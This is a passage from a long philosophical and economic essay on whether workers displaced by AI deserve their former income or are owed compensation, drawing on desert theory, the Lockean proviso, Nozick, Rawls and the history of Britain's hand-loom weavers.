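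Chhabria used the third row to decide whether authors had suffered harm, and something like the second to describe the usual remedy. The gap between the two can be narrowed, because the price of a licence depends on how it is bargained for. A translator who bargains alone gets very little, since the firm hardly needs her. If all translators could refuse together, none would accept less than 12,500 a year. The clients could afford that. They would pay 33,000 a year with the weaker system (30,000 to her and 3,000 to the firm) but pay only 6,000 with the better one, so they could pay another 12,500 and still save 14,500. Whether a licence replaces half of her loss or almost none therefore depends on whether the law lets authors bargain as a group. Competition law often forbids this unless it makes an exception, as it does for societies that license music.

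Some people will feel that a firm that cheated should not benefit from a guess about what it might have done honestly. This seems right when the thing it took is what won the customers. Someone who steals a rival's client list and calls everyone on it should pay for the clients who leave. Someone who steals a rival's van and uses it to start a better delivery service should return the van and pay for its use, but not for the lost customers, because a hired van would have won them too. The agency's corrections resemble the client list, while a single translator's old texts, among millions, resemble the van.

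American copyright law can also make an infringer hand over profits that come from the infringement. That does not help the translator much, because the firm makes only 2,000 a year from her former clients. The clients gained 54,000, but they did not copy her work.

If the aim is to help people who lost work to AI, even generous payments for appropriated writing would often go to the wrong people. A translator who retired ten years ago may have written thousands of the pages in the training set and lost no income. A new graduate who has published nothing loses the career she prepared for, but has no writing to be paid for.

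## Whether the displaced deserve what they used to earn

People who lose work to a machine often say that they deserved better. This complaint doesn't depend on anyone having copied their work, so a graduate who has published nothing can make it as readily as a translator whose pages went into a training set. It doesn't depend on legal rights either. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Desert* separates what people deserve from what an institution's rules entitle them to. Suppose a rich man leaves everything to a grandson who is wealthy and cruel, and nothing to a granddaughter who is poor and kind. The grandson is legally entitled to money he doesn't deserve, and the granddaughter may deserve some of it despite having no legal claim to it.

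The translator is not entitled to 60,000 a year once her contracts have run out, but she may still deserve it. A claim about desert involves a person, what they deserve, and the basis on which they deserve it. A student, for example, deserves a high grade because her work was excellent. The American philosopher Joel Feinberg held that the basis must be a fact about the deserving person.

A claim that someone deserves something can leave open who has to provide it. An athlete may train for years for a competition that the organisers cancel at the last minute. She deserved the chance to compete, though perhaps nobody owed it to her. Similarly, a translator displaced by AI could deserve her former income even if nobody owes it to her.

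Philosophers have mostly proposed three bases for deserving income: what the work contributes to other people, the effort it takes, and the burdens it places on the worker, for which pay should compensate.

### What her work contributes

The American economist John Bates Clark gave the idea of contribution its best-known economic form. In *The Distribution of Wealth* (1899), he argued that a natural law governs incomes and, without friction, would give everyone involved in production the wealth they create.

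Clark's measure was the marginal product, which is how much less a business would produce without a worker if it hired nobody new and the others rearranged their work as well as they could. Suppose ten bakers make bread worth 1,000 a day and nine would make bread worth 920. The tenth adds 80. If the bakery pays her less, a rival can profit by hiring her away, and if it pays her more, it loses money on her. Competition therefore pushes her wage towards 80. Fiorito and Vatiero explain that Clark thought this result had ethical significance because he took marginal products under perfect competition to measure each participant's contribution to society.

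In *Spreading the Wealth Around* (2010), the Harvard economist N. Gregory Mankiw revived the idea that people's pay should reflect their social contribution, calling it the "Just Deserts Theory". In *Defending the One Percent* (2013), he imagined a perfectly equal society in which an entrepreneur invents a product, as Steve Jobs did with the iPod, and becomes much richer than everyone else. One possible response is to leave public policy alone, since the starting point was acceptable and the entrepreneur "improved it for everyone". The example is persuasive partly because nobody in it loses. An AI firm that leaves a translator 25,000 a year poorer has not improved things for everyone, even if it contributes a great deal to its customers.

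The British political philosopher David Miller defended the same basis more cautiously in *Principles of Social Justice* (1999). He treated marginal product as a rough measure of how much someone's work benefits others, and wanted fair equality of opportunity alongside it. He also counted need and equality as separate principles of justice. His argument defends markets at their best, and it could also justify unequal wages in a socialist economy that used markets.

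The translator is a hard case for all these versions. She has the same skill, works the same hours and produces the same pages as last year. Before AI, clients who lost her would have had to pay 60,000 for those pages elsewhere, and now they would have to pay 6,000. Measured this way, her contribution has fallen by nine-tenths. Anyone who thinks people deserve according to their contribution must say either that she now deserves a tenth as much for the same work, or that the price never measured what she deserved.

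The claim that she now deserves less is less absurd than it sounds. Someone who carries water up to a village does the villagers less good once they have laid a pipe, even if the bucket is as heavy as ever. The translator can also do other work, and in the job that pays 35,000 she presumably contributes about that much, so by Clark's standard she gets what she deserves. But if the theory is right, a competitive market can never displace people into an income lower than they deserve, because their pay and what they deserve fall together. Workers who used to argue that they deserved their high wages because the market paid them cannot consistently claim to deserve the same wages once the market pays less.

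A defender who takes the other option needs a different measure. Behrle's *Desert and Economic Interdependence* mentions one, the most that buyers would pay rather than go without. Suppose the translator's clients would pay up to 100,000. Her pages are then worth 100,000 both before and after the AI arrives, so she deserves as much as she did before. But by the same measure the AI firm's pages are also worth 100,000, and the firm would deserve that much a year for a service that costs it 4,000 to provide.

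Using prices to measure contribution raises a further problem. Thomas Hurka (2014) asks in *Desert* how anyone could put an economic value on a massage or a musical performance except by looking at what the customer paid. If there is no other way, Hurka argues, Miller's claim that the market gives people what they deserve means only that the market pays what it pays. Hurka prefers to measure contribution by how much it satisfies other people's preferences, after allowing for how others would adjust if the person stopped working. This avoids the circularity but doesn't help the translator, since her clients can now satisfy their preferences almost as well without her.

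Even a perfect measure of her contribution would not settle how much she deserves to be paid. Baumann (2014), in *Defending the One Percent?*, complains that Mankiw never supplies a "desert function", a rule for turning an amount of contribution into an amount of pay. The claim that she deserves a tenth as much assumes that pay should be proportional to contribution. A flatter rule might leave her with half, and the idea of contribution doesn't determine which rule is right.

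### Effort and the costs of learning a trade

If people deserve income for their effort, the translator deserves as much as ever, because she works as hard as she did before. But it is hard to say who should pay her. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Desert* distinguishes between deserving a raise and deserving a raise *from one's boss*. An employee who has worked hard all year can reasonably claim the second. Once the translator's clients leave, she no longer works for anyone in particular. The AI firm never received her effort, if it trained on licensed text, and her former clients have no more reason to pay for it than for a stranger's.

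Effort alone is also an odd basis for income. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy observes that effort usually counts only when its goal seems worthwhile. Hurka gives the example of a person who works hard at counting blades of grass and deserves nothing for it. He also thinks a person whose skin gives off a pleasant scent deserves nothing, because benefiting everyone nearby takes them no effort. He therefore multiplies contribution by effort, so a person deserves nothing if either is zero.

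Adding and multiplying give very different results for people whom machines displace. Compare the translator with an interpreter who works equally hard and whose work AI has not yet affected. The units below are arbitrary.

| | Contribution | Effort | Desert if added | Desert if multiplied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interpreter | 10 | 10 | 20 | 100 |
| Translator before AI | 10 | 10 | 20 | 100 |
| Translator after AI | 1 | 10 | 11 | 10 |

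If we add the two amounts, the translator now deserves 55% of what the interpreter does. If we multiply them, she deserves 10%. The grass-counter is a good reason to multiply, but he chose a pointless activity, while she chose a useful one that other people later made nearly worthless. Many people will feel that this difference should affect what she deserves. But it has more to do with what she could reasonably expect when she chose her career, and isn't a difference in effort or contribution.

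Feinberg proposed that pay should compensate for the burdens of a job, including danger, unpleasantness and years of training, and later philosophers, including George Sher and Julian Lamont, have defended versions of the idea. Suppose the translator's training cost her 100,000 in fees and lost earnings. Translation paid 25,000 a year more than her next-best job, so, ignoring interest, she recovered the cost in four years. If she has worked for twenty years, she is owed nothing more for her training. A graduate who finished the same course last month has recovered nothing and has a claim for the full 100,000. On this basis the veteran deserves the least, even though she has the most to lose, and the graduate's claim seems to fall more naturally on the university that took the fees than on an AI firm.

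Hurka objects that the theory would stop people from gaining by their work. If justice requires pay to compensate exactly for the burdens of a job, a doctor should end up no better off than if she had never studied medicine, which hardly anybody believes. Defenders could answer that compensating for burdens is a minimum, and that workers may keep whatever they earn above it. The veteran could then have rightly kept her extra income in the good years, but she would still have no claim to go on receiving it.

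### Luck, signals and rules

Some critics think it is a mistake to try to match market incomes to desert. In *The Ethics of Competition* (1923), the economist Frank Knight compared business to a game whose results depend on ability, effort and luck. He objected to treating the winnings as deserved, because people are not responsible for much of the ability they bring. In *Abstract Economics as Absolute Ethics* (1966), he still held that what individuals produce owes much more to their biological and social inheritance than to their past efforts. The economist Robert Solow raised a similar objection to Mankiw in *Greg Mankiw and the One Percent*. Solow allowed that someone born beautiful, clever or tall may have a more valuable marginal product, but denied that such a person deserves more for it. On this view, if the translator grew up speaking two languages at home, she never deserved all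 of her 60,000.

Hurka replies that talent contributes nothing until its owner chooses to use it. The translator could have stayed in bed, so whether she contributed at all depended on her choice to work. People also accept that luck affects desert in other areas. A would-be murderer who misses deserves a lighter sentence than one who hits, even if they aimed equally well. Diners poisoned by a careless restaurant deserve compensation, though they did nothing to bring the poisoning about.

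This is a fair defence of people with unusual talents, but it is less useful for explaining a fall in income. The translator made the same choice to work in both years, and that choice made a difference of 60,000 in one year and 6,000 in the other.

In *Liberty, Desert and the Market* (2004), the political philosopher Serena Olsaretti argued that people can deserve unequal incomes only if they had a fair opportunity to become more or less deserving, which real markets do not ensure. If two friends leave school together and one studies languages while the other studies nursing, neither can know which job software will be able to do first. Miller can answer that his theory already requires fair equality of opportunity, and Behrle notes that someone who bases desert on contribution could discount whatever part of it is sheer luck. But a consistent discount would also apply to the years when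 the translator earned 60,000, since her income then depended on the luck that few people knew her two languages, as her loss now depends on the bad luck that a machine can translate them.

The economist F. A. Hayek agreed with critics that markets don't reward merit, but still defended them. In *The Constitution of Liberty* (1960), he distinguished the value of what someone does for others from the merit of doing it, which depends on effort, intentions and the difficulties the person overcame. He thought a free society has to pay for value, because nobody knows enough about other people to pay them for merit, and an authority that tried would have to supervise their lives. On this view, the fall in the translator's pay from 60,000 to 6,000 is a sign that other people now need her more elsewhere, not a judgment on her. If she were paid for merit, she would have no reason to move.

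Hayek's argument explains well why the price should fall, but not why she should bear the whole cost of responding to the fall. A fixed grant, paid whatever she did next, would leave her just as much reason to take the job at 35,000. And although nobody can measure her moral character, it is easy to find out how long she trained. Hayek's case for letting prices work also gives defenders of AI fortunes no ground for saying that the winners deserve their winnings.

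In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), the American philosopher John Rawls denied that people deserve any particular income before institutions fix the rules. He argued that nobody deserves their talents or the family they start out in, and that even the willingness to make an effort depends partly on upbringing. Once just rules exist, people can claim what those rules led them to expect. On his view, the translator did not deserve any particular income apart from such rules, just as a shot isn't worth any number of points until a game has rules for scoring.

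One reply is that much of Rawls's discussion attacks an easy target, the idea that income should match moral virtue. As Hurka says, defenders of economic desert don't hold this view, since a greedy surgeon and a generous one deserve the same fee for the same operation. Desert also seems useful for criticising rules. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a slave society whose rules require the strong to work without pay, and nobody would say the strong deserve this. Rawls can answer that he meant only just rules, but then he must say what makes them just, and some philosophers will want to cite effort or contribution.

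Napoletano (2024), in *Desert or dignity?*, raises a more recent objection that doesn't depend on luck. The paper argues that a wage is one half of an exchange, and that it is strange to single out this half as something a person can deserve. If a gardener pays for seeds and the shop keeps both the seeds and the money, the shop has broken an agreement, and it adds nothing to say that the gardener also deserved the seeds. Defenders can reply that work takes up years of a person's life, while buying seeds takes ten minutes, and that what people do with their lives is the kind of thing that makes them deserving. However, a freelance translator who sells finished pages is uncomfortably close to the seed shop, and a gardener who switches to a cheaper shop hasn't denied the first shopkeeper anything he deserved.

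### What the owners of AI deserve

The winners do not obviously pass these tests either. Measured by price, the AI firm contributes only 2,000, the amount of its profit. If a rival cuts the price to what the translations cost to provide, the firm's contribution falls to nothing, much as the translator's did, even though its engineers work as hard as before. The firm's owners can take credit for the 54,000 that clients save only if no other firm would soon have sold AI translation, because that saving is measured against a world in which nobody sold it.

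Behrle gives a more general argument that successful people deserve less credit than they may claim. A hundred workers build a magic house that multiplies any wheat put in it by a hundred. Each brings some mud or thatch, but the house would have been built without any one worker's share. Then 99 of them put in one bushel each and the last puts in ten, and they get 10,900 back. By marginal product, the last worker deserves 1,000 bushels and the others 100 each. Behrle finds this hard to believe, because without the house the last worker would have had only ten bushels, and the others helped to build it as much as she did. Marginal product doesn't count their help, because no single builder made a difference.

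One could object that the house multiplied everyone's wheat equally, so the ratio should stay at ten to one. Behrle answers that the last worker's contribution of 1,000 depends almost as much on the builders as on her, since it would be zero without her work and ten without theirs. This suggests giving the builders about half the credit for each person's contribution. If half the wheat goes into a pool that they share equally, the last worker gets 554.5 bushels and each of the others 104.5, so the ratio falls to a little over five to one.

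A large training set resembles the house, because the firm could spare any one translator's work but not everyone's. Workers far from the software industry can be in the same position. Behrle's *You Didn't Earn That* gives the example of lithium miners. Without lithium, all else being equal, there would be no batteries or electronic devices, and the work of a product manager at Apple would have no value. The miners' pay doesn't reflect this, because their employers pay them individually and can do without any one of them.

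The comparison with the house is imperfect because the builders knew what they were building, while most translators didn't know they were helping to train anything. This difference matters if credit requires a shared purpose, but it seems to matter less if the question is only whether the firm's owners can take all the credit.

Gar Alperovitz and Lew Daly extended the argument to earlier generations in *Unjust Deserts* (2008). They argued that most of today's wealth comes from knowledge those generations built up, so the people who now receive that wealth deserve only a small part of it. They drew on work by economists such as Solow, who estimated in 1957 that technical progress accounted for about seven-eighths of the growth in American output per hour between 1909 and 1949. That figure includes the ideas of people alive at the time, so it doesn't measure inheritance alone. AI fits Alperovitz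 and Daly's argument well because its makers rely on centuries of mathematics, decades of publicly funded computer science, and languages that no individual invented.

Behrle, who discusses a similar argument by the philosopher David Alm, points out that the dead have no claim to today's output, so their contributions don't compete with those of the living the way one worker's share competes with another's. But it doesn't follow that whoever finishes the job can also claim the dead people's part. A mason who puts the last stone on a cathedral hasn't built the cathedral, even if all the other masons died long ago. If they left their work to nobody in particular, it is at least as plausible that everyone now alive inherits it together.

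A better objection is that the inheritance was open to everyone. Behrle makes a similar point about the rule of law, using the example of castaways who agree to live by certain rules. All of them benefit from the rules, so if one then produces more than the rest, the others can't demand an equal share just because she relied on the rules too. Similarly, anybody could have read the mathematics that AI firms used. This objection is strong where people have roughly equal chances to use what they inherit, but weaker where using it requires billions of dollars' worth of chips.

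The inheritance argument also applies to the translator, who relied on dictionaries, grammars and two languages that other people had created. Suppose 80% of every income comes from inherited knowledge. Then 1,600 of the firm's profit of 2,000 belongs to everybody, and so did 48,000 of her old income. The argument therefore supports taxing all incomes and dividing the proceeds equally. Her share would help in the year she lost her clients, but it would be no larger than the share of a neighbour who had never worked as a translator.

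Even if the owners don't deserve their gains, it doesn't follow that the people they displaced deserve them. When one of Hart's two walkers reaches the banknote first, neither has done anything to deserve it. If an owner's profits are undeserved, there is one less reason to let him keep them, which is relevant when a parliament is considering a tax. Showing that the money should go to the translator takes a separate argument. The owner may also claim the profits as the product of his own labour or property, which is different from claiming that he deserves them.

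The clients gained far more than the firm and did even less to deserve it, since someone else invented the AI. But hardly anyone thinks shoppers must deserve a lower price before paying it.

### Shares and rivals

Hurka thinks that economic desert is entirely comparative. People in a poor economy and a rich one might make the same efforts and contributions, and each economy might divide its income in proportion to them. People in the rich one would earn far more, but it would be strange to say that they come closer to earning what they deserve. Real disputes about pay are often comparative too. When one sports star gets a raise, others of the same standard demand one, though none had complained before. In the late 1970s, some British trade unionists opposed their unions' agreement with the government to hold down wages because it was narrowing the gaps between grades of worker.

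If Hurka is right, the translator can object to how her income compares with other people's, but she never deserved 60,000 as such. She now earns 35,000 while the interpreter, with similar training and equal effort, still earns 60,000. Their different contributions may justify some of the gap, but if effort also counts, the gap should probably be smaller. Many such gaps together make a reasonable case for taxing people whose skills happen to have kept their value to help those whose skills have not. Desert best supports claims of this kind, about how a society shares its income.

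Awkwardly for comparative desert, the gap between the translator and the interpreter would close just as well if AI took the interpreter's clients too. Hurka accepts that levelling down of this kind can be an improvement in one respect, but the translator would be no richer. If AI halved everybody's income, nobody would have a complaint based on comparative desert.

A claim about shares is also hard to turn into a complaint against the AI firm, which doesn't decide what interpreters earn and can't correct the ratio by raising its own prices. Desert supports a complaint about a particular decision mainly when somebody has committed to choosing on merit. Napoletano mentions the usual explanation of why nepotism is wrong, which is that the best-qualified applicant deserved the job. Suppose a publisher promises a contract to whoever submits the best sample translation. The translator submits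 the best one, but the manager owns shares in the AI firm and gives the firm the contract. She deserved that contract and can complain to the publisher. Her old clients wanted their pump manuals in English and never held such a contest.

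## Whether owners of labour-replacing technology owe those it leaves worse off

The owners of an AI system can argue that it is theirs because they made it, instead of claiming that they deserve its profits. John Locke gave the best-known defence of this idea, but he attached a condition that people who lose work to a machine may be able to use against its owners.

Locke argued in *Two Treatises of Government* (1689) that the earth belongs to everyone in common, but that each person owns his own body and therefore his labour. Someone who gathers apples in a wild wood joins his labour to them, so they become his, "at least where there is enough, and as good, left in common for others". He doesn't need everyone's permission, because people would have starved waiting for it. On Locke's view, others have no complaint because he has left enough for them. *On water drinkers and magical springs*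 (Lambrecht, 2015) quotes Locke's comparison with a man who takes a long drink from a river and leaves the whole river for the next person.

Philosophers call this condition the Lockean proviso. Read literally, it is almost impossible to meet today, because anyone who fences off a field leaves less land for the rest. In *Anarchy, State and Utopia*, Nozick (1974) therefore used a weaker version. Taking an unowned thing makes it yours only if the people who are no longer free to use it end up no worse off, after any compensation you give them. Nobody may take the only water hole in a desert and charge what he likes. The limit also applies to someone who owned one of many water holes if all the others dry up, even though he did nothing to cause it.

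Whether someone is worse off depends on the situation used for comparison, which philosophers call the baseline. Nozick's baseline is a world where people may use natural resources but nobody owns them. He thought life there would be so poor that private property would leave people worse off only in a catastrophe.

### Why inventions are a test case

An AI firm's most valuable possessions may be ideas, which it can patent or keep as trade secrets. Any number of people can use an idea at once, but only so many can use a field. *Are Patents and Copyrights Morally Justified?* (1990) describes this as the relevant difference between ideas and tangible goods. An inventor seems to leave everyone else with all the land, goods and ideas they had before, so inventions should satisfy the Lockean proviso more easily than almost any other property. If even inventors owe something to people their property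 leaves worse off, other owners presumably do too.

*Justifying intellectual property* explains that a patent stops others from using an invention even if they came up with it themselves, while trade secret law only stops them from getting it improperly. Nozick therefore thought that independent inventors should be free to use and sell what they invent. He also wanted patents to expire after roughly the time it would have taken someone else to make the same discovery.

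The philosopher Samuel Duncan uses the proviso to reach a much more demanding conclusion. Duncan (2020), in *Labour-Based Justifications of Intellectual Property and the Problem of Disruptive Innovations*, argues that people who defend intellectual property by appeal to labour must accept special obligations to those who lose work because of it. The argument runs roughly like this:

1. People own their inventions because they own the labour that produced them.
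2. Labour creates property only if it leaves nobody significantly worse off, or if the owner compensates those it does leave worse off.
3. Some inventions leave people significantly worse off by putting them out of work.
4. The owners of those inventions must therefore compensate these people or give up their claim to own the inventions.

In a summary of the article *Intellectual Property and the Problem of Disruptive Innovations*, Duncan gives the example of the digital camera, which led to mass layoffs at the film maker Kodak and devastated the economy of Rochester, New York. He contrasts such inventions with the *Harry Potter* books, which he thinks leave nobody meaningfully worse off, though rival children's authors might disagree. He thinks a universal basic income would not settle what the people who profit from a disruptive invention owe, because general taxpayers would fund it and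 the usual proposal of about $1,000 a month is too small.

The argument's weak point is that owning an invention and using it have different effects. Suppose the AI firm publishes its translation software and gives up every right to it. Competition then brings the price of a year's translations down from 6,000 to the 4,000 they cost to provide, and the translator still ends up in the job that pays 35,000. If she loses just as much when nobody owns the software, the firm's ownership did not cause her loss. Duncan's conclusion also allows the firm to give up the patent instead of paying her, in which case she would get no compensation.

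But not every owner can use this reply. Lambrecht distinguishes creators who would make something only in return for exclusive rights from opportunists who would have made it anyway and take the rights because they can. If the AI firm is an opportunist, its patent did not cause the translator to lose her clients, but it stops other people from using software that would have existed anyway. If the firm would not have built the software without a patent, the patent deprives nobody of software they would otherwise have had, but without the patent the translator would still have her clients. The standard defence of patents is that they bring about inventions that would not otherwise exist, and to the extent that this is true, they also bring about the displacement those inventions cause.

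### Worse off than when?

The translator's pay has fallen by 25,000, but AI has made some things she buys cheaper. If that saves her 3,000 a year, she now lives about as well as she could have on 38,000 last year. In a world without private property or invention, she might have a living worth 2,000. That figure is a guess, though any plausible one would be low.

The table compares her position with three baselines. The last column is for the version of her story in which AI has taken every other job and nobody helps her.

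| Baseline | With the job at 35,000 | With no work at all |
|---|---|---|
| Last year, just before the AI | 22,000 worse off | 60,000 worse off |
| The AI exists, but anyone may copy it | about the same | about the same |
| No private property or invention | 36,000 better off | 2,000 worse off |

Duncan needs a baseline like the one in the top row. He gets unexpected support from Moore's (2012) *A Lockean Theory of Intellectual Property Revisited*, which defends intellectual property but also uses this baseline. Moore compares people's well-being immediately before someone creates a thing and excludes them from it with their well-being afterwards. He argues that the baseline has to move because people's positions change as they acquire things. It would be odd to judge what happens to a translator with a career by asking how she would have lived as a gatherer.

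Moore admits that this baseline creates what he calls a competition problem. In his example, two people write nearly the same program at the same time, and one has a distribution deal that lets him swamp the market. The other loses her expected profits, so he seems to have violated the proviso, though most people think he may own and sell his program. Moore replies that her opportunities always included the possibility that someone would undercut her, so they were worth less than the profits she hoped for.

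This reply reduces the translator's claim but does not remove it. If there was already a one-in-five chance last year that software would take her clients, her expected pay was 55,000 instead of 60,000, and she has lost 20,000 relative to that. Moore adds that it doesn't matter whether the inventor or the wider system compensates people, as long as they end up no worse off. If Moore is right, a large enough payment out of general taxes could satisfy the proviso. That would answer Duncan's complaint that the wrong people pay for a basic income, but not his complaint that it is too small.

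Nozick's idea about when patents should expire suggests another limit on compensation. If a rival would have built equally good software two years later, the firm only brought her loss forward by two years. Using the top row's figure, it would owe her at most 44,000 rather than 22,000 a year for the rest of her career.

On Nozick's baseline, in the bottom row, she has no claim while she has the other job. In a note, he allowed compensation for the liberties civilisation took from people only to those, if any, for whom civilisation was a net loss. A translator with no work and no help might be one of them, but she could claim only enough to bring her up to 2,000, which is closer to relief than to compensation for a lost career. It is also unclear why the AI firm in particular should pay. She cannot gather food because other people own the land, and they are in much the same position as the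 man whose water hole is the last one left.

Defenders of the market sometimes propose an even weaker test, on which the proviso is satisfied for good if private property makes people richer on average. Gordon (1993), in *A Property Right in Self-Expression*, objects that a condition so easily met constrains nothing. Locke was concerned with what each person inherits, so in her view one person's gain cannot cancel another's loss. This seems right as a reading of a rule meant to leave nobody with grounds for complaint, because the clients' gain of 54,000 doesn't explain why the translator should have none.

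### Withholding a new thing and removing an old opportunity

Nozick also has a reply that does not depend on a low baseline. In his example, a medical researcher makes a new drug from common chemicals and sells it only on his own terms. He has not made patients worse off, because they can still get the chemicals, and the drug would not exist without him. By the same reasoning, an AI firm that charges a high price for its system, or refuses to sell it, does not deprive people of anything they would otherwise have had.

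This is a good answer to people who want the AI and cannot get it, but the translator has the opposite complaint. If the firm had never put its system to use, she would still be earning 60,000. A patient who cannot buy the drug keeps the prospects he had before it existed, whereas the sale of AI translations took away an opportunity she was already using. Duncan's point about labour is also strongest here, because it is awkward to base property on the importance of people's labour and then ignore an invention's effect on other people's ability to use theirs.

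Gordon argues more generally that new things can harm people by changing the world they depend on. In her example, someone invents an enzyme that improves health, and it is added to the drinking water. Some people then become unable to digest ordinary food without it. If the inventor can stop them from making the enzyme, they will starve even though there is plenty of food and every raw material is still there. Moore replies that this depends on whether they agreed to take the enzyme and its risks. The translator, unlike her clients, never agreed to use AI.

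Even so, Gordon's theory gives the translator less than she might hope. Gordon holds that the proviso protects people's ability to use what is common to all, and that harms to other interests don't count. People who depend on the enzyme may therefore make it themselves. A translator who can no longer work at the speed clients expect might have a right to use the AI, but she would then sell translations at the same low price as everyone else with access to it.

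Nozick also explicitly ruled out the translator's complaint. He wrote that the proviso does not cover the way someone worsens a seller's position by taking materials, making some of what the seller sells, and competing with him. He gave no reason in that passage, but one follows from the liberty view. When someone fences off a water hole, other people lose the freedom to use something that nobody owned, whereas the translator has lost only buyers. Displacement does remove an opportunity she already had, but anyone who calls this a breach of the proviso has to explain why the proviso should protect opportunities that exist only while other people choose to provide them.

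Some libertarians accept a different proviso that might help in extreme cases. *The Role of Nature in the Self-Ownership Proviso* (Rodgers 2021) discusses the philosopher Eric Mack's version, which forbids people from acquiring or using property in ways that severely disable others' "world-interactive powers". A translator can still use her abilities in a worse job, but perhaps not if nobody will hire her and she has no land or tools of her own. Mack and others base this rule on the idea that people own themselves, but *The self-ownership proviso* (2018) argues that self-ownership cannot support it.

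### Land, energy and chips

The proviso is easier to apply to the physical things AI needs than to the ideas behind it, because two people can run the same software but cannot both build on the same field or use the same unit of electricity. According to the legal scholar Fried in *Left Libertarianism*, left-libertarians hold that people own themselves and the products of their labour but have no right to a disproportionate share of the world's external resources. Spafford (2023) goes further in *You Own Yourself and Nothing Else*, arguing that the proviso implies nobody owns any natural resources, because taking them always leaves others worse off in a way it forbids.

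Nozick's own reasoning may lead in this direction. Lehto (2026), in *A Point So Fundamental*, asks why Nozick's argument for letting patents expire should apply only to inventions. If an inventor's rights should end around when someone else would have had the same idea, perhaps a landowner's rights should be limited too, since other people would have found the land eventually. Nozick might answer that independent discovery is a special problem for inventions, but Lehto doubts that this settles the matter.

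Suppose a new data centre pushes up the price of electricity and adds 300 a year to the translator's bill. She pays more because someone else is using a scarce resource, which is much closer to what Locke had in mind than the loss of her clients. A natural remedy would be to tax such resources and share the proceeds equally. But every household nearby pays the same 300 and has the same claim, including those that have gained from AI. Her bill would rise just as much if the data centre only recommended films, and she would still lose 25,000 if the translation system ran on a single solar panel. The proviso therefore gives her a better claim over the electricity than over the lost clients, but the electricity is only a small part of her loss.

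Chips are scarce, but people make them, so they resemble the researcher's drug more than the water hole. If one company bought up all the chips, rivals who wanted to build their own AI would have the clearest complaint. Nozick thought the proviso could rule out buying the whole supply of something as well as taking it, although he expected rising prices to stop anyone from buying it all.

### Nye's argument from left to right

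Howard Nye tries to avoid choosing between theories of property. In *Technological Displacement and the Duty to Increase Living Standards* (2020), he argues that both Rawls's theory and Nozick's support political action to raise displaced workers' living standards, for example through a basic income, better education or higher minimum wages.

Rawls held that inequalities must work to the greatest benefit of the least advantaged. Nye says that displacement has hit poor and low-skilled workers hardest, and he assumes that some of these measures would help them without doing more harm than good. A society that accepts Rawls's principle therefore has a duty to adopt those measures. Nye thinks people with more moderate views should agree, because they accept that the state may tax the rich lightly to prevent enormous harm to others.

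Nye's evidence covers several decades of automation. Average US wages, adjusted for inflation, fell from $23.68 an hour in 1973 to $22.65 in 2018, and one study found that 41% of displaced manufacturing workers were still unemployed or had left the labour market three years after losing their jobs. BIEN, a network of basic-income advocates, gives more recent figures on AI itself. Its *AI is speeding up the deadline for basic income* (2026) reports that US employers announced 97,006 job cuts in May 2026 and gave AI as the reason for 38,579 of them, although BIEN accepts that AI may not have caused all of those.

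However, Rawls's principle does not give priority to people because they were displaced. A translator earning 35,000 a year is better off than many people who never had a well-paid skill to lose, and those people would come first.

Libertarians are harder to persuade. One of the three arguments Nye offers them concerns past injustice. Nozick held that people have a right to compensation when someone has acquired property by force or fraud. Nye argues that most workers who now face destitution would probably not face it if nobody had driven their ancestors off common land, enslaved them or stolen their territory. He adds that governments paid for much AI research with taxes on ordinary workers, which a strict libertarian regards as theft. Lehto's reading of Nozick gives this argument some support. Nozick's example of a rough rule for correcting unknown injustices was to make society's worst-off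 group as well off as possible. He called the example implausible, but he also said that nobody could use his theory to condemn a particular scheme of transfer payments without first looking into the history.

Past injustice and present displacement, however, affect different people. Under this argument, a descendant of slaves who still has a good job has a claim, while a displaced worker whose ancestors were enslavers may have none. Everyone who paid the taxes could also ask for the money back, whether or not AI has affected their work.

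In his second argument, Nye imagines five shipwrecked people swimming towards an island. The first to arrive claims all of it and lets the others ashore only if they become his slaves. To rule out such a demand, Nye proposes a proviso that people must help others escape destitution if they can do so fairly easily and their wealth traces back to an acquisition that did not leave those others enough. He concludes that the high earners who have gained most from AI must help workers who would otherwise be destitute.

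This rule is attractive, but Nozick instead compared people's position with what it would have been if nobody had owned anything, and some of them might have been destitute then as well. A libertarian who follows him on this can consistently reject Nye's rule. Those who accept Nye's rule have a reason to support relief for the destitute, but not to replace any of the translator's lost pay while she has another job.

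The last argument is about climate change. Libertarians think the state may use force to stop people from harming others, and greenhouse gas emissions harm others. The state may therefore tax people to pay for clean energy, and building it would create jobs for displaced workers. Nye calls the higher living standards a "nice side-effect". The argument would equally support another policy that cut emissions just as well without hiring anybody.

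## What displaced workers lost and received, from hand-loom weavers to AI

The theories of property discussed so far disagree about whether anyone owes money to people whose work a machine takes over. Parliaments, courts and employers have still had to decide this many times, and their decisions show which losses they have been willing to compensate and why.

### The hand-loom weavers

In the 1780s and 1790s new spinning machines filled Britain with cheap cotton yarn, and the people who wove it into cloth on looms at home did very well. Then their pay collapsed. Acemoglu and Johnson (2024), in *Learning from Ricardo and Thompson*, give these figures, in which twelve pence (d) make a shilling (s):

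| | 1806 | 1820 | Early 1830s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weekly pay of a hand-loom weaver | 20s | 8s 3d | 6s 3d |
| Number of hand-loom weavers | 184,000 | 240,000 | about 240,000 |
| Power looms in Britain | hardly any | 14,150 | 100,000 or more |

Adjusted for inflation with a price index by the economic historian Robert Allen, a hand-loom weaver's pay more than halved between 1806 and 1820, when it was about a quarter of its level in the good years before 1800. Weavers who moved to a factory also gave up control over their hours and worked under close surveillance. Few had that choice, because factories employed only about 11,000 people in weaving in 1820.

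The power loom seems to have come late, judging by Acemoglu and Johnson's own figures, though they blame it for much of the weavers' loss. Even if each power loom in 1820 did the work of three weavers, the looms replaced only about 42,000 weavers in total. Weaving was easy to learn, and 56,000 more people took it up while pay was falling. Until about 1820, weavers probably suffered more from competition with each other and bad trade than from machines. The machines that put hand spinners out of work had also created the demand for weaving, which partly explains weavers' high pay in the 1790s. A weaver who measured his loss from 1797 was therefore comparing his pay with a level that other people's displacement had helped to raise.

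Some textile workers believed that the law protected them. A statute of 1563 required magistrates to set wages in many trades. Wool finishers in Yorkshire could cite an old ban on the gig mill, a machine that did part of their work, and the stocking makers of Nottinghamshire had a charter regulating their trade. Parliament repealed the ban in 1809 and the wage clauses in 1813. The wage clauses had long been out of use, according to *The Industrial Revolution*, an economic history. But weavers in Bolton and elsewhere petitioned to keep them, and the House of Commons apparently never asked how repeal would affect the weavers.

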